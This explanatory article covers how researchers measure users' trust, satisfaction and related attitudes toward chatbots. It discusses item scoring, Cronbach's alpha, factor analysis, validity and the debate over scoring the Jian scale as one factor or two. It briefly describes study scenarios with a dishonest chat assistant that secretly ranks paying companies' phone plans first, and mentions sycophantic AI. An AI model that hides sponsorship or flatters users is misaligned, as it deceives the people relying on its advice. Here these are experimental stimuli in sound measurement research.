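# Questionnaires for measuring users' trust, satisfaction, frustration and sense of social presence with chatbots

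## How a questionnaire turns answers into a measurement

Researchers who test chatbots, also known as conversational agents (systems that users talk or write to in ordinary language), usually give users a questionnaire to find out what they thought. In a typical session, a woman spends ten minutes asking a chatbot which phone contract would suit her. She then rates twelve statements about the system, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The researcher combines her twelve ratings into one number and records it as her trust in the chatbot. The twelve statements make up the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure trust in automated systems and which researchers now use widely for AI.

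Trust, satisfaction, frustration and social presence are constructs, meaning qualities that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from answers to several questions. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Satisfaction is the user's judgement of how well the exchange met their needs. Frustration is irritation at being held up while pursuing a goal. Social presence is the sense that one is interacting with another social being.

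Questionnaires are useful because chat logs only sometimes show how users feel. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) sorted the messages in ChatGPT logs and found open frustration in lines such as "thats still wrong", which were among the strongest predictors that a user would not continue. But most people do not express their feelings in the chat or press the feedback buttons. In Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

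Behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of attitude. Someone may follow a chatbot's advice because she trusts it or because she has no time to check it. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish trust from reliance, which means acting on a system's output, and argue that a study that records only reliance has not measured trust.

People are poor at reporting their own habits, which is a weakness of questionnaires. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described how they used large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, and then shared their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. A questionnaire is a reasonable way to measure how someone felt about a chat, but chat logs are better for measuring how often they do something.

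### From ratings to a score

Each statement in a questionnaire is an item, and a scale is a set of items whose answers combine into one score, or sometimes several. The response format is the set of answers people can choose from. The example uses seven points from "not at all" to "extremely", while other studies use five points, degrees of agreement, or a slider from 0 to 100.

Suppose the woman rates the five unfavourable statements about the chatbot 2, 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the seven favourable ones 5, 4, 5, 6, 6, 5 and 4. A high rating for "The system is deceptive" means low trust, so the researcher has to reverse the unfavourable ratings before averaging. Since ratings run from 1 to 7, the researcher subtracts each unfavourable one from 8, which gives 6, 7, 5, 4 and 6. The mean of all twelve ratings is then 63 divided by 12, or 5.25.

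Items that need this treatment are reverse-worded. They offer some protection against people who tick the same column all the way down the page, since someone who answers 6 to everything scores 4.33, close to the middle of the scale. They also introduce errors, because some respondents miss the change of direction and answer the opposite of what they mean.

Some researchers add the ratings up instead of averaging them. *Mind the Style* (2026), which compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one, used a satisfaction inventory of 19 items, each rated from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 19 to 133. A total of 95 equals a mean of 5, and a reader has to divide by the number of items before comparing it with a paper that reports means.

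A subscale is a group of items within a questionnaire that has its own score. The researcher could average the woman's seven favourable ratings (5.0) and her five unfavourable ones, left as she gave them (2.4), to get separate scores for trust and distrust. Researchers have scored the Jian scale both as a single scale and as two subscales. The choice depends on how people's answers to the items correlate, which researchers examine with the factor analysis described below.

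Many chatbot studies also use single questions, often alongside scales. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a usability test of a product-advice chatbot, asked people after every task "How satisfied were you with the chatbot interaction during the task?" and gave them a longer usability scale at the end of the session. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured the chatbot's objectivity with one item and its responsiveness with six, which asked how much the chatbot made people feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

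A single question takes a few seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat it often without tiring people, but the result then depends on one wording. Any one answer contains some error, such as a slip of the mouse or an odd reading of the word "integrity". If these errors are random, they tend to cancel out over several items, and the average is closer to the person's real position. *Scale validation in applied health research* traces this reasoning to classical test theory and adds that the assumption of random errors never fully holds, because reading earlier statements affects how people answer later, similar ones. Still, the average of several imperfect answers is usually more accurate than one of them. Scharowski and colleagues advise against single items for other reasons: they suit complex constructs less well, researchers seldom develop or test them rigorously, and many appear in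 only one study, which makes results hard to compare. The team did use one single item, a slider for perceived risk, but only to confirm that people saw their riskier scenario as riskier.

### Reliability, and what alpha hides

Reliability is how consistently a scale measures, across its items or across occasions. Checking consistency across occasions takes a second session, in which the same people rate the same chatbot again. Consistency across items takes only one sitting, so it is much the cheaper figure to obtain, and the usual statistic for it is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, alpha depends on just two things, the number of items *k* and the average correlation *r* between them:

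alpha = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

A correlation of 0 means that a person's answer to one item doesn't help predict their answer to another, and a correlation of 1 means that the two answers rise and fall together exactly.

Three items that correlate at .80 on average give a top line of 3 × .80 = 2.40 and a bottom line of 1 + 2 × .80 = 2.60, so alpha is .92. Twelve items that correlate at only .50 on average give 12 × .50 = 6.00 and 1 + 11 × .50 = 6.50, so alpha is again .92. The same alpha can therefore come from three statements that nearly repeat one another or from twelve that are only moderately related. With *k* set to 1, the formula returns *r*, so one item from the longer scale would have a reliability of .50, and the increase to .92 comes from using twelve items.

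*Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* notes that textbooks treat values from about .70 to .95 as acceptable. Some authorities recommend a ceiling of .90, because a very high alpha may mean that the items repeat the same question in different words. Few papers consider the number of items when interpreting alpha, though the formula makes this easy to do for recent work. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measured trust with four statements: that AI chatbots are reliable, that they are dependable, that they have integrity, and that "I can trust AI chatbots". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) compared the full Jian scale with a three-item short form. Solving the formula for *r* gives the average correlation between items for each published alpha. The results are approximate because published alphas usually also account for how widely answers to each item spread.

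| Study | Scale | Items | Alpha | Average correlation it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* | Jian scale, short form | 3 | .97 | .92 |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Trust in AI chatbots | 4 | .93 | .77 |
| *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* | Jian scale, full | 12 | .95 | .61 |
| *Mind the Style* | Communication satisfaction | 19 | .71 | .11 |

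*Mind the Style* describes its alpha of .71 as high internal consistency, but that is weak for nineteen items, because it means the average pair of statements was barely correlated. The inventory did far better in its original validation on conversations between people, where the two halves of the questionnaire agreed at about .90 to .97. Something changed between that study and the chatbot version, which is easy to miss because an alpha of .71 would pass the conventional threshold.

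The short form of the Jian scale has the opposite problem, a loss of breadth. On its three items, respondents rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. The researchers chose these items largely because they correlated best with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the system, and selecting items this way tends to favour near-synonyms. They dropped the statement about integrity. But the short form still registered lower trust when the researchers described an assistant that acted without integrity, so the loss of breadth did no visible harm in that test.

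Near-duplicate wording can inflate alpha, though it is hard to say in general by how much. When Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, corrected for shared meaning between three questions about academic competition, alpha fell from .90 to .79. The data came from 37 students, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide.

A high alpha does not prove that the items measure one thing. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculated alpha for a twelve-item scale made up of two unrelated sets of six, with correlations of .70 within each set and zero between them. The result was .85. A researcher who mixed six items on trust with six on how entertaining the chat was could get the same alpha, but the average score would not measure either trust or entertainment.

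Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, argue that alpha remains useful as a lower bound, meaning that a score's true reliability is at least as high as its alpha. This is compatible with Cortina's calculation, because a score that mixes two constructs can still be repeatable. A related coefficient, omega, estimates the same consistency without assuming that every item reflects the construct equally strongly. For the trust items of the Jian scale, Scharowski and colleagues found an alpha of .94 and an omega of .95, so the choice between them hardly mattered in that case.

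### Factor analysis

Researchers examine the correlations between items to see whether they measure one thing or several. A factor is a dimension that explains why answers to a group of items rise and fall together. If people who find a chatbot reliable also find it dependable, but their answers about deception vary independently, two factors will explain the answers better than one.

Exploratory factor analysis groups items without assuming in advance which ones belong together. Software takes the correlation between every pair of items (66 pairs for a scale of twelve) and searches for a small number of factors that could have produced them. It gives each item a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the item follows that factor. The researcher then decides how many factors to keep, often by discarding any that explain no more than a factor extracted from random data would, and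 names each one for what its items have in common. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) started with 33 items and kept 27 on two factors, named cognitive and affective trust. Their alphas, .98 and .96, are high enough that some of the items may be redundant.

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor. The software then finds the loadings that bring this model as close as possible to the real answers, and a few fit indices measure the remaining gap. Exploratory and confirmatory analysis work best in sequence, on different people. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports an exploratory analysis of 270 people's answers to the Jian scale, which produced two factors, but the item "I am wary of the system" loaded on both (.40 and .48). The researchers then tested the item in each factor with another 270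 people, and the model fitted better with the item grouped among the unfavourable statements.

In the larger test, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that performed well or badly, and collected 2,970 sets of ratings on the Jian scale. They then compared the one-factor model that the scale's inventors had proposed with a model that had separate factors for trust and distrust.

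| Fit index | What it expresses | Usual cut-off | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Misfit, adjusted for the complexity of the model | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between the correlations the model implies and the real ones | .08 or lower | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | Improvement over a model in which no items are related | .95 or higher | .887 | .952 |

The two-factor version fits better on every index and meets two of the three cut-offs, so the researchers recommend scoring trust and distrust separately. The evidence against a single factor is strong, but the two-factor version's RMSEA of .103 is well outside the cut-off, so two factors don't describe the answers especially well either.

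The cut-offs come from a simulation by Hu and Bentler, who generated artificial data from models with three factors and 15 items and looked for the values that best separated right models from wrong ones. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, explain that the indices also depend on sample size, the strength of the loadings and the distribution of answers, so the same value may indicate a poor model in one study and an acceptable one in another. They recommend calculating new cut-offs for each study design. When *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* applied one method for doing this to a set of published models, only 14% passed on CFI, 14% on RMSEA and a third on SRMR. The cut-offs are best used as rough guides, and comparing two models of the same data, as in the table, is safer than judging either one alone.

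Factor analysis also cannot establish what a factor represents. In the Jian scale, all the distrust items are unfavourable statements and all the trust items are favourable, so people who misread or resist negative wording could produce two factors without having two attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and defend their interpretation on theoretical grounds.

### Validity

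Validity is the extent to which a score means what it is taken to mean. There are several kinds, each supported by different evidence.

A questionnaire has content validity if its items cover the construct as the researcher defined it. A trust questionnaire for a medical chatbot would lack it if it asked about accuracy but not about honesty or the handling of private details. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry reviews a 19-item scale by Körber, who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions. The items ask about other matters, such as whether the developers are trustworthy and whether the respondent already knows similar systems, and the reviewers judged that they did not capture the definition. A mismatch can also lie in what the items refer to. The trust items in *The Decision to Verify* concern AI chatbots in general, while its warmth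 items concern the answers that the chatbot in the study had just given.

A questionnaire has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with measures of things that theory says are related. People who score high on trust in a particular chatbot should also score high on another trust questionnaire about the same chat. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, trust on the Jian scale correlated at .85 with a separate scale of situational trust. Such tests depend on the theory being sound. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the predictions that trust in an AI system would go with a general readiness to trust machines and with a general readiness to trust other people. The first prediction mostly held and the second mostly did not. The paper treats the second result as a finding about people rather than a flaw in the scale. That may well be right, but the same result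 could have counted against the scale.

Discriminant validity, or divergent validity, means that a score does not correlate too strongly with measures of different things. If a chatbot's trust scores and satisfaction scores correlated at .95, the two questionnaires would be measuring the same general impression. Trust on the Jian scale correlated at .41 with a measure of positive mood, which is a plausible relationship but weak enough to show that the scale is not a mood questionnaire.

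Criterion validity is the extent to which a score agrees with an outside standard. The videos provided a standard because the researchers had built some of the chatbots to fail. One chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while another said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Average trust was 4.57 out of 7 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. The scale separated the two, but almost any question about the chatbots would have done so too. A harder test would compare a chatbot that is right nine times in ten with one that is right eight times in ten, which is closer to the differences designers care about.

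Predictive validity is the same idea, but with a criterion measured later. A trust score collected today might predict whether the user checks the chatbot's answers next week. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* provides partial evidence of this kind. Trust scores predicted how strongly people intended to use a system, and models that included them explained more than 70% of the differences in intention. But participants stated their intention minutes after rating their trust, in a similar seven-point format, and had only read about the system. The researchers call for tests against actual behaviour.

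### What "validated" means

Papers often describe a questionnaire as validated, which means only that someone has gathered evidence that a particular wording supported a particular use in a particular group of people. Scharowski and colleagues, for example, changed "the system" to "the AI" throughout the Jian scale and tested it on adults in the United States who had watched short videos. Their evidence applies directly to studies like theirs, but less to a study of Brazilian teenagers who have talked to a companion chatbot for months. Comparing the two groups' scores would also require measurement invariance, meaning that the scale works the same way in both groups.

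A validated scale can fail to reproduce its earlier results even in a slightly different setting. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5, How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues tested two validated scales with 122 people in preparation for a study of AI chatbots. On a 12-item scale of AI literacy, 47 of the 66 pairs of items had low correlations and the original factors did not reappear, so the researchers dropped it. A 12-item scale of trust in computers did better, but produced three factors instead of the original four. A sample of 122 is small for this kind of analysis, so some of the discrepancy may be noise. A larger sample might have reproduced the trust scale's original factors, but this seems less likely for the literacy scale.

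Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of the publications that use an existing trust questionnaire for AI alter its items. Few check the altered version afterwards. They recommend that researchers examine the scale's structure in their own data before interpreting scores. If the sample is too small for that, they recommend publishing the answers so that others can pool them and test the structure.

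## Trust in automation and the Jian scale

Researchers who study trust in chatbots take most of their concepts from earlier work on automation, meaning machines such as autopilots and navigation systems that do a job while a person supervises. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two accidents in which supervisors trusted such machines too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to take over from the autopilot even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

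### Trust and the concepts around it

The previous section defined trust as an attitude held under uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition comes from Lee and See and, according to Scharowski and colleagues, is the most common one in research on human trust in AI. It requires something to be at stake, so someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France when she already knows the answer may like or dislike the chatbot, but she is not trusting it.

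The emphasis on vulnerability comes from a 1995 model of trust within organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who also separated trust from trustworthiness. Trust is the attitude of the person who depends on someone else, while trustworthiness is whatever makes the other party worth depending on. The model divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See adapted this division to machines, using performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its developers built it).

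A machine's actual trustworthiness can differ from its perceived trustworthiness, or how trustworthy users think it is. Many trust questionnaires mainly measure perceived trustworthiness, with items on how competent or well-meaning the system seems. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort existing measures into judgements of trustworthiness, attitudes of trust, and trusting behaviours, of which reliance is the main example.

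Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to misuse, as on the Royal Majesty, and too little leads to disuse, where people ignore a system that would have helped them. Researchers can't measure calibration with a questionnaire alone. They also need a record of how well the system performs, because an average trust rating of 5.5 out of 7 may be far too high for a chatbot that invents a fifth of its references and too low for one that never invents any.

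Distrust can be seen either as the low end of the trust scale or as a separate attitude, an active expectation that the system will fail or do harm. In the second view, a person can have any level of distrust, whatever their level of trust. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust and distrust are two ways of coping with uncertainty. A trusting person sets aside the possible bad outcomes and goes ahead, while a distrustful person concentrates on them and takes precautions.

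Scharowski and colleagues illustrate these concepts with a user who has learned that a chatbot writes excellent poems but cannot supply accurate scientific references. He perceives it as trustworthy for poems and untrustworthy for references, so he relies on it for poems but double-checks every reference. If the chatbot really is good at one task and bad at the other, his attitudes are well calibrated. His distrust of the references is also more than a lack of trust. On his first day with the chatbot he had no reason to trust or distrust it, but now he expects false references and guards against them.

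The user in the example can read a poem and judge its quality before he uses it, so little uncertainty remains, and his attitude may be closer to satisfaction than to trust. It would be trust if he asked for a poem in Portuguese, which he cannot read, and sent it to a friend in Lisbon.

### How Jian and colleagues built the scale

By the late 1990s several questionnaires measured trust in machines, some of them based on research into trust between romantic partners. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a technical report for the US Air Force, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that each questionnaire rested on its designer's own theory of trust. Researchers usually cite the article that followed in 2000. The team wanted to derive a questionnaire from the way ordinary people use words, and to test the assumptions that distrust is the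 opposite of trust and that people think of trust in machines much as they think of trust in other people. The first assumption was worth testing because the team's method came from a study of sitting, which had found that comfort and discomfort involve different factors.

The team began with 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described in writing what they understood by trust and distrust, and marked each word as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The researchers dropped words that most students thought irrelevant or that the students disagreed about, added new ones from the descriptions, and ended up with 96 words.

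Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Each person rated the words for only one of these concepts and in only one setting: trust in general, trust between people, or trust between people and automated systems. The words' average trust and distrust ratings had correlations of −.96, −.95 and −.95 in the three settings, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation. The researchers concluded that trust and distrust lie on a single dimension and don't need separate questionnaires.

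That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The correlations are across words, and no participant had rated a machine. They show that another group regards words like "loyalty", which one group associates with trust, as the opposite of distrust. A person can still have opposite feelings about the same thing, as many people do with love and hate. Averaging over a group of raters also removes most individual disagreement, which pushes a correlation towards −1.

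For the last step, the team kept 30 words, 15 related to trust and 15 to distrust. Thirty people, ten for each setting, rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky", from "totally different" to "almost the same". The researchers then ran a cluster analysis, which starts with every word on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar words or groups until a tree connects them all. Cutting the tree at a chosen level of similarity leaves separate groups of words. The team chose a level that gave about as many groups as an earlier factor analysis had suggested. This produced twelve groups, and the team wrote one statement for each.

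| No. | Item | Words in the cluster behind it | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is deceptive | lie, deception, cheat, falsity, phony, misleading, betray | Distrust |
| 2 | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | steal, sneaky | Distrust |
| 3 | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | suspicion, distrust, mistrust | Distrust |
| 4 | I am wary of the system | beware | Distrust |
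| 5 | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | harm, cruel | Distrust |
| 6 | I am confident in the system | confidence, assurance | Trust |
| 7 | The system provides security | security | Trust |
| 8 | The system has integrity | integrity, honor | Trust |
| 9 | The system is dependable | loyalty, fidelity | Trust |
| 10 | The system is reliable | reliability, trustworthy, honesty, promise, love, friendship | Trust |
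| 11 | I can trust the system | entrust | Trust |
| 12 | I am familiar with the system | familiarity | Trust |

Some of the statements don't fit their clusters closely. "The system is reliable" represents a cluster that includes friendship and love as well as reliability. Item 12, on familiarity, is the oddest, because people can be familiar with a system they don't trust. It is on the list because "familiarity" formed its own group in every setting.

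The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* entry, an expert review of the 2000 article, finds that the scale meets 6 of 13 criteria for good scale development (a 46% rating). The article doesn't define trust and reports no reliability figure or test of validity. Participants rated single words, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements.

The reviewers also complain that the items seem to come from the word clusters for trust between people, which would be an awkward origin for a questionnaire about machines. The technical report's diagrams give that impression, because the words behind the items appear in exactly the same order as in the tree captioned as trust between people. But the report's written description of the machine clusters also fits that tree. For instance, it places "suspicion" with both "mistrust" and "distrust". More likely, somebody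 swapped the captions of two diagrams.

Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed" and described the experiment it still needed, in which a system gets worse and researchers check whether people both rely on it less and rate it lower. They also said they had developed it to measure a general feeling of trust in automated systems, not trust in one system that respondents had used, but researchers now routinely use it for a particular chatbot minutes after a chat. Some later work treats the word studies as the missing experiment. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, adapted the scale and treated trust and distrust as opposite extremes on the basis of Jian's "experiments validating the measure".

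In 2008, Spain, Bustamante and Bliss ran the first independent test of the scale, in which 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid. According to *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), a model with two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted the students' answers better than a single-factor model. Familiarity was only weakly related to the other trust items, with a loading of .34.

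Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, that the scale skews answers toward positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. This skew matters most when researchers interpret a score by itself, for example by treating an average above the midpoint of 4 as proof that users trusted the chatbot. Comparing two chatbots on the same scale is less of a problem, provided that the skew raises both scores by about the same amount.

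### Testing the scale with videos

The study by Scharowski and colleagues, whose factor analysis appeared in the previous section, is a much larger test and the most direct one for chatbots. Each participant watched one of the chatbot videos described there and one video of a self-driving car. The researchers randomised which of the two systems worked properly and which failed. The working car drove safely through a city, while the failing one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants completed the Jian scale and rated the situation's risk from 0 to 100.

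The table gives the average ratings. The researchers refused to calculate a combined score, so the one in the last column is derived from the other two columns by reversing the distrust average and weighting each average by its number of items.

| Video | Risk (0–100) | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) | Implied combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 8.3 | 4.57 | 2.31 | 5.04 |
| Bad chatbot | 45.9 | 2.00 | 4.81 | 2.50 |
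| Good car | 39.3 | 4.10 | 2.90 | 4.52 |
| Bad car | 89.2 | 2.06 | 4.95 | 2.47 |

The scale separates good systems from bad ones very clearly, whichever score is used, but it is much less sensitive to the stakes. People thought the bad car was about twice as risky as the bad chatbot, yet they trusted the two almost equally. Both trust averages are close to the bottom of the scale, so there may have been little room for a difference.

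The good chatbot scored only 4.57 for trust, although it made no mistakes. On a separate questionnaire about trust in the particular situation, it scored 5.49 out of 7. Different response labels may explain some of the gap, but it is also hard to say after a short video that a chatbot "provides security" or that one is "familiar" with it. Participants rated the risk at only 8 out of 100, so the video barely meets Lee and See's conditions for trust.

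Two factors fitted these answers better than one, but trust and distrust scores still correlated at −.70. The researchers contrast this with the correlations of about −.95 that led Jian and colleagues to assume a single dimension. The figures are not directly comparable, because the older ones concern words and the new one people's ratings of a system.

Part of the −.70 also comes from the design of the experiment. Half of the systems were good and half were bad, and nearly everyone trusts a good system more and distrusts it less, which alone produces a negative correlation. Removing the differences between the four videos, using the published averages and spreads, leaves a correlation of about −.46. So among people who had watched the same video, those who trusted the system more usually distrusted it less, but only moderately so. Opinions about a single short video vary less than opinions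 about good and bad systems together, which also weakens the correlation. Even so, −.46 is far from the near-perfect negative correlation that a single dimension implies.

### Written scenarios and the three-item short form

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the scale with written scenarios instead of videos. In the first two of its four studies, each participant read about one system, such as a chat assistant on a comparison website that recommends a phone plan. The first study varied competence. The competent assistant finds a plan that the customer is happy with, while the incompetent one recommends a plan with poor reception and too little data, which the customer is stuck with for six months. The second study varied honesty. The dishonest assistant puts the plans of paying companies at the top of the list without saying so.

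The full scale detected both kinds of failure. Average combined trust in the phone assistant was 5.03 when it was competent and 3.38 when it was not, and 5.09 when it was honest and 2.83 when it was not. The factor analyses again pointed to two factors, and the fit was close to that in the video study (CFI .96, RMSEA .09). However, both models compared in the confirmatory analysis had two factors, so the paper doesn't directly test whether a single factor would have fit as well.

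The short form keeps only the items on confidence, reliability and trust, because twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly during a conversation. Some items represented the whole scale much better than others. "I can trust the system" correlated with the rest at between .84 and .91, depending on the system and study, while the familiarity item correlated at only .33 to .39.

The last two studies, with 182 and 180 participants, covered only the phone assistant. Some participants answered the full scale and others the short form. The table shows the results, including Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 counts as large.

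| What varied | Version | Bad assistant | Good assistant | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Full, 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Competence | Short, 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Honesty | Full, 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| Honesty | Short, 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

The short form separated good from bad assistants at least as well as the full one. The paper takes the honesty result as evidence that omitting the integrity item does no harm. But the dishonest assistant also gave worse advice, leaving the customer with a plan that was "more expensive than you needed", so participants may have lowered their ratings because of the bad outcome and not the hidden sponsorship. A better test would describe an assistant that recommends a good plan while secretly favouring its sponsors. Someone could reasonably call that assistant reliable but lacking in integrity, and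 only the full scale has an integrity item.

All three short-form items come from the trust side of the scale, so the short form measures only the trust factor, not distrust. Because it is quick, it is useful for tracking trust from one answer to the next, but its scores are not interchangeable with combined scores from the full scale. No participant in these studies completed both versions, so the researchers could not check how closely one person's two scores would agree.

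### One score or two

The two teams found similar factors but gave opposite advice on scoring. Scharowski and colleagues recommend separate trust and distrust scores, and strongly advise against reversing the distrust items or adding all the items into one total. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on trust in AI, including explainable AI (XAI), also objects that a single total mixes two factors. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* keeps the combined score. It argues that the twelve items have high internal consistency and so appear to measure a similar construct, and that the two factors may be an artefact or may both reflect a broader trust construct.

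The consistency argument is weak, because Cortina's example in the previous section had an alpha of .85 for two unrelated sets of items. The suggestion of a broader construct is more plausible, since two factors that correlate this strongly could well share a common source, such as a general opinion of the system.

What a combined score loses is easiest to see with three imaginary users:

| User | Trust (7 items) | Distrust (5 items) | Distrust reversed | Combined score |
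|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.2 | 6.8 | (7 × 2 + 5 × 6.8) / 12 = 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | (7 × 4 + 5 × 4) / 12 = 4.0 |
| C | 6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | (7 × 6 + 5 × 1.2) / 12 = 4.0 |

User A might be a newcomer who has no reason yet to trust or suspect the chatbot. User B answered in the middle throughout, perhaps out of indifference. User C feels both strong trust and strong suspicion. A needs some experience with the chatbot and C needs help with whatever is causing alarm, but a designer can't tell the three users apart if each has a combined score of 4.0.

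How much this matters depends on how common users like A and C are. Trust and distrust usually move in opposite directions, so C in particular must be rare. When an experiment compares two chatbots' average scores, the combined score will often lead to the same conclusion as the separate ones, as it does for the videos above.

The combined score can even be more sensitive than separate trust and distrust scores. Wright and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people worked with a target-spotting agent under four conditions. In the last condition, participants had to supply missing parts of the agent's reasoning themselves. The combined score was significantly lower in this condition than in the one before it. The separate trust score also fell, but the drop was just short of statistical significance, and the distrust score did not change reliably. Both scores moved a little in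 the expected direction, and combining them made the change easier to detect. Wright and colleagues still recommend separate scores.

#### Is distrust an artefact of the wording?

The main objection to separate scores is that the second factor may come from the way the questions are phrased. Scharowski and Perrig (2023) explain how this could happen in *Distrust in (X)AI*. Some respondents settle into a pattern after a few items and stop noticing that the direction has changed. Careful readers may not see "deceptive" as the opposite of "reliable" in the way the researcher does. People with neutral opinions may agree mildly with both favourable and unfavourable statements. These responses weaken the correlation between the two kinds of item, and factor analysis then sorts them into two groups. The paper cites research in which careless answers from 10% of respondents were enough to distort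 a scale's factors.

The System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire on how easy a product is to use, is a well-known precedent. Its items also split into a favourable and an unfavourable group. Lewis and Sauro advised researchers to keep treating it as one scale because there is no theoretical reason to think usability and its opposite are different things.

Scharowski and colleagues reply that trust is different because such a theory exists. Their 2023 paper cites the example of Roosevelt and Stalin, who trusted and distrusted each other at the same time during the Second World War. It also cites brain-imaging studies that link trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. Schoorman and colleagues, however, argued that if trust and distrust are opposites, little is gained by treating them as separate, and that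 researchers who claimed to measure distrust had merely reversed questions about trust.

In the video study, positive mood correlated at .41 with trust and −.17 with distrust, while negative mood correlated at .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, each mood would correlate about equally strongly with both, in opposite directions. This suggests that distrust is a separate attitude, but answering habits could also produce the pattern. Like the trust scale, the mood questionnaire has separate favourable and unfavourable items, and people who are generally reluctant to endorse unfavourable statements would hold back on both questionnaires.

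Wright and colleagues provide better evidence against careless answering, though they did not set out to. They pooled questionnaires from six army studies and, before the analysis, deleted those with the same answer throughout. They also deleted any in which at least three of the five distrust ratings were identical to at least four of the seven trust ratings, because they considered such answers contradictory. This rule removes many people who missed the change of direction, but also people like user C, who might really have felt both ways. The remaining 503 questionnaires still produced two factors, which correlated at .56 after reversal. A separate analysis using one questionnaire from each of 91 people produced the same two factors, correlated at .69. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

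Differences in meaning are harder to rule out. Most of the distrust items concern bad intentions, such as deception and underhandedness, while most of the trust items concern competence. Someone who thinks a chatbot is incompetent but has no intentions could rate it low on both. The phone-plan results fit this idea. The incompetent assistant scored 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short form, a gap of 0.79, perhaps because participants were unwilling to call a merely useless assistant deceptive. The gap for the dishonest assistant was only 0.27. With roughly 45 people in each group, the difference between the gaps could be chance. If it isn't, the two factors are real, but the distrust items partly measure judgements of character.

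Scharowski and colleagues illustrate high trust combined with high distrust with a user who trusts a chatbot's poems but checks its references. This example doesn't settle whether trust and distrust need separate scores. The Jian scale asks about "the system" without naming a task, so the user has to give one answer for two very different experiences. If a researcher asked him about the poems and the references separately, he might report high trust and low distrust for the poems, and the reverse for the references. A single dimension would be enough to describe each of those attitudes. For a general-purpose chatbot, naming the task in the questions may clarify the answers more than splitting the score.

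Researchers could test the wording objection directly by adding favourably worded distrust items and unfavourably worded trust items, such as "The system is unreliable". If the items then grouped by meaning, that would support treating distrust as a separate attitude. If they grouped by tone, the second factor would look like an artefact of the wording.

Until then, researchers lose nothing by publishing both scores, because readers can calculate the combined score from them as (7 × trust + 5 × (8 − distrust)) / 12. Readers cannot recover the two separate scores from the combined score alone.

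## Trust scales written for AI and for chatbots

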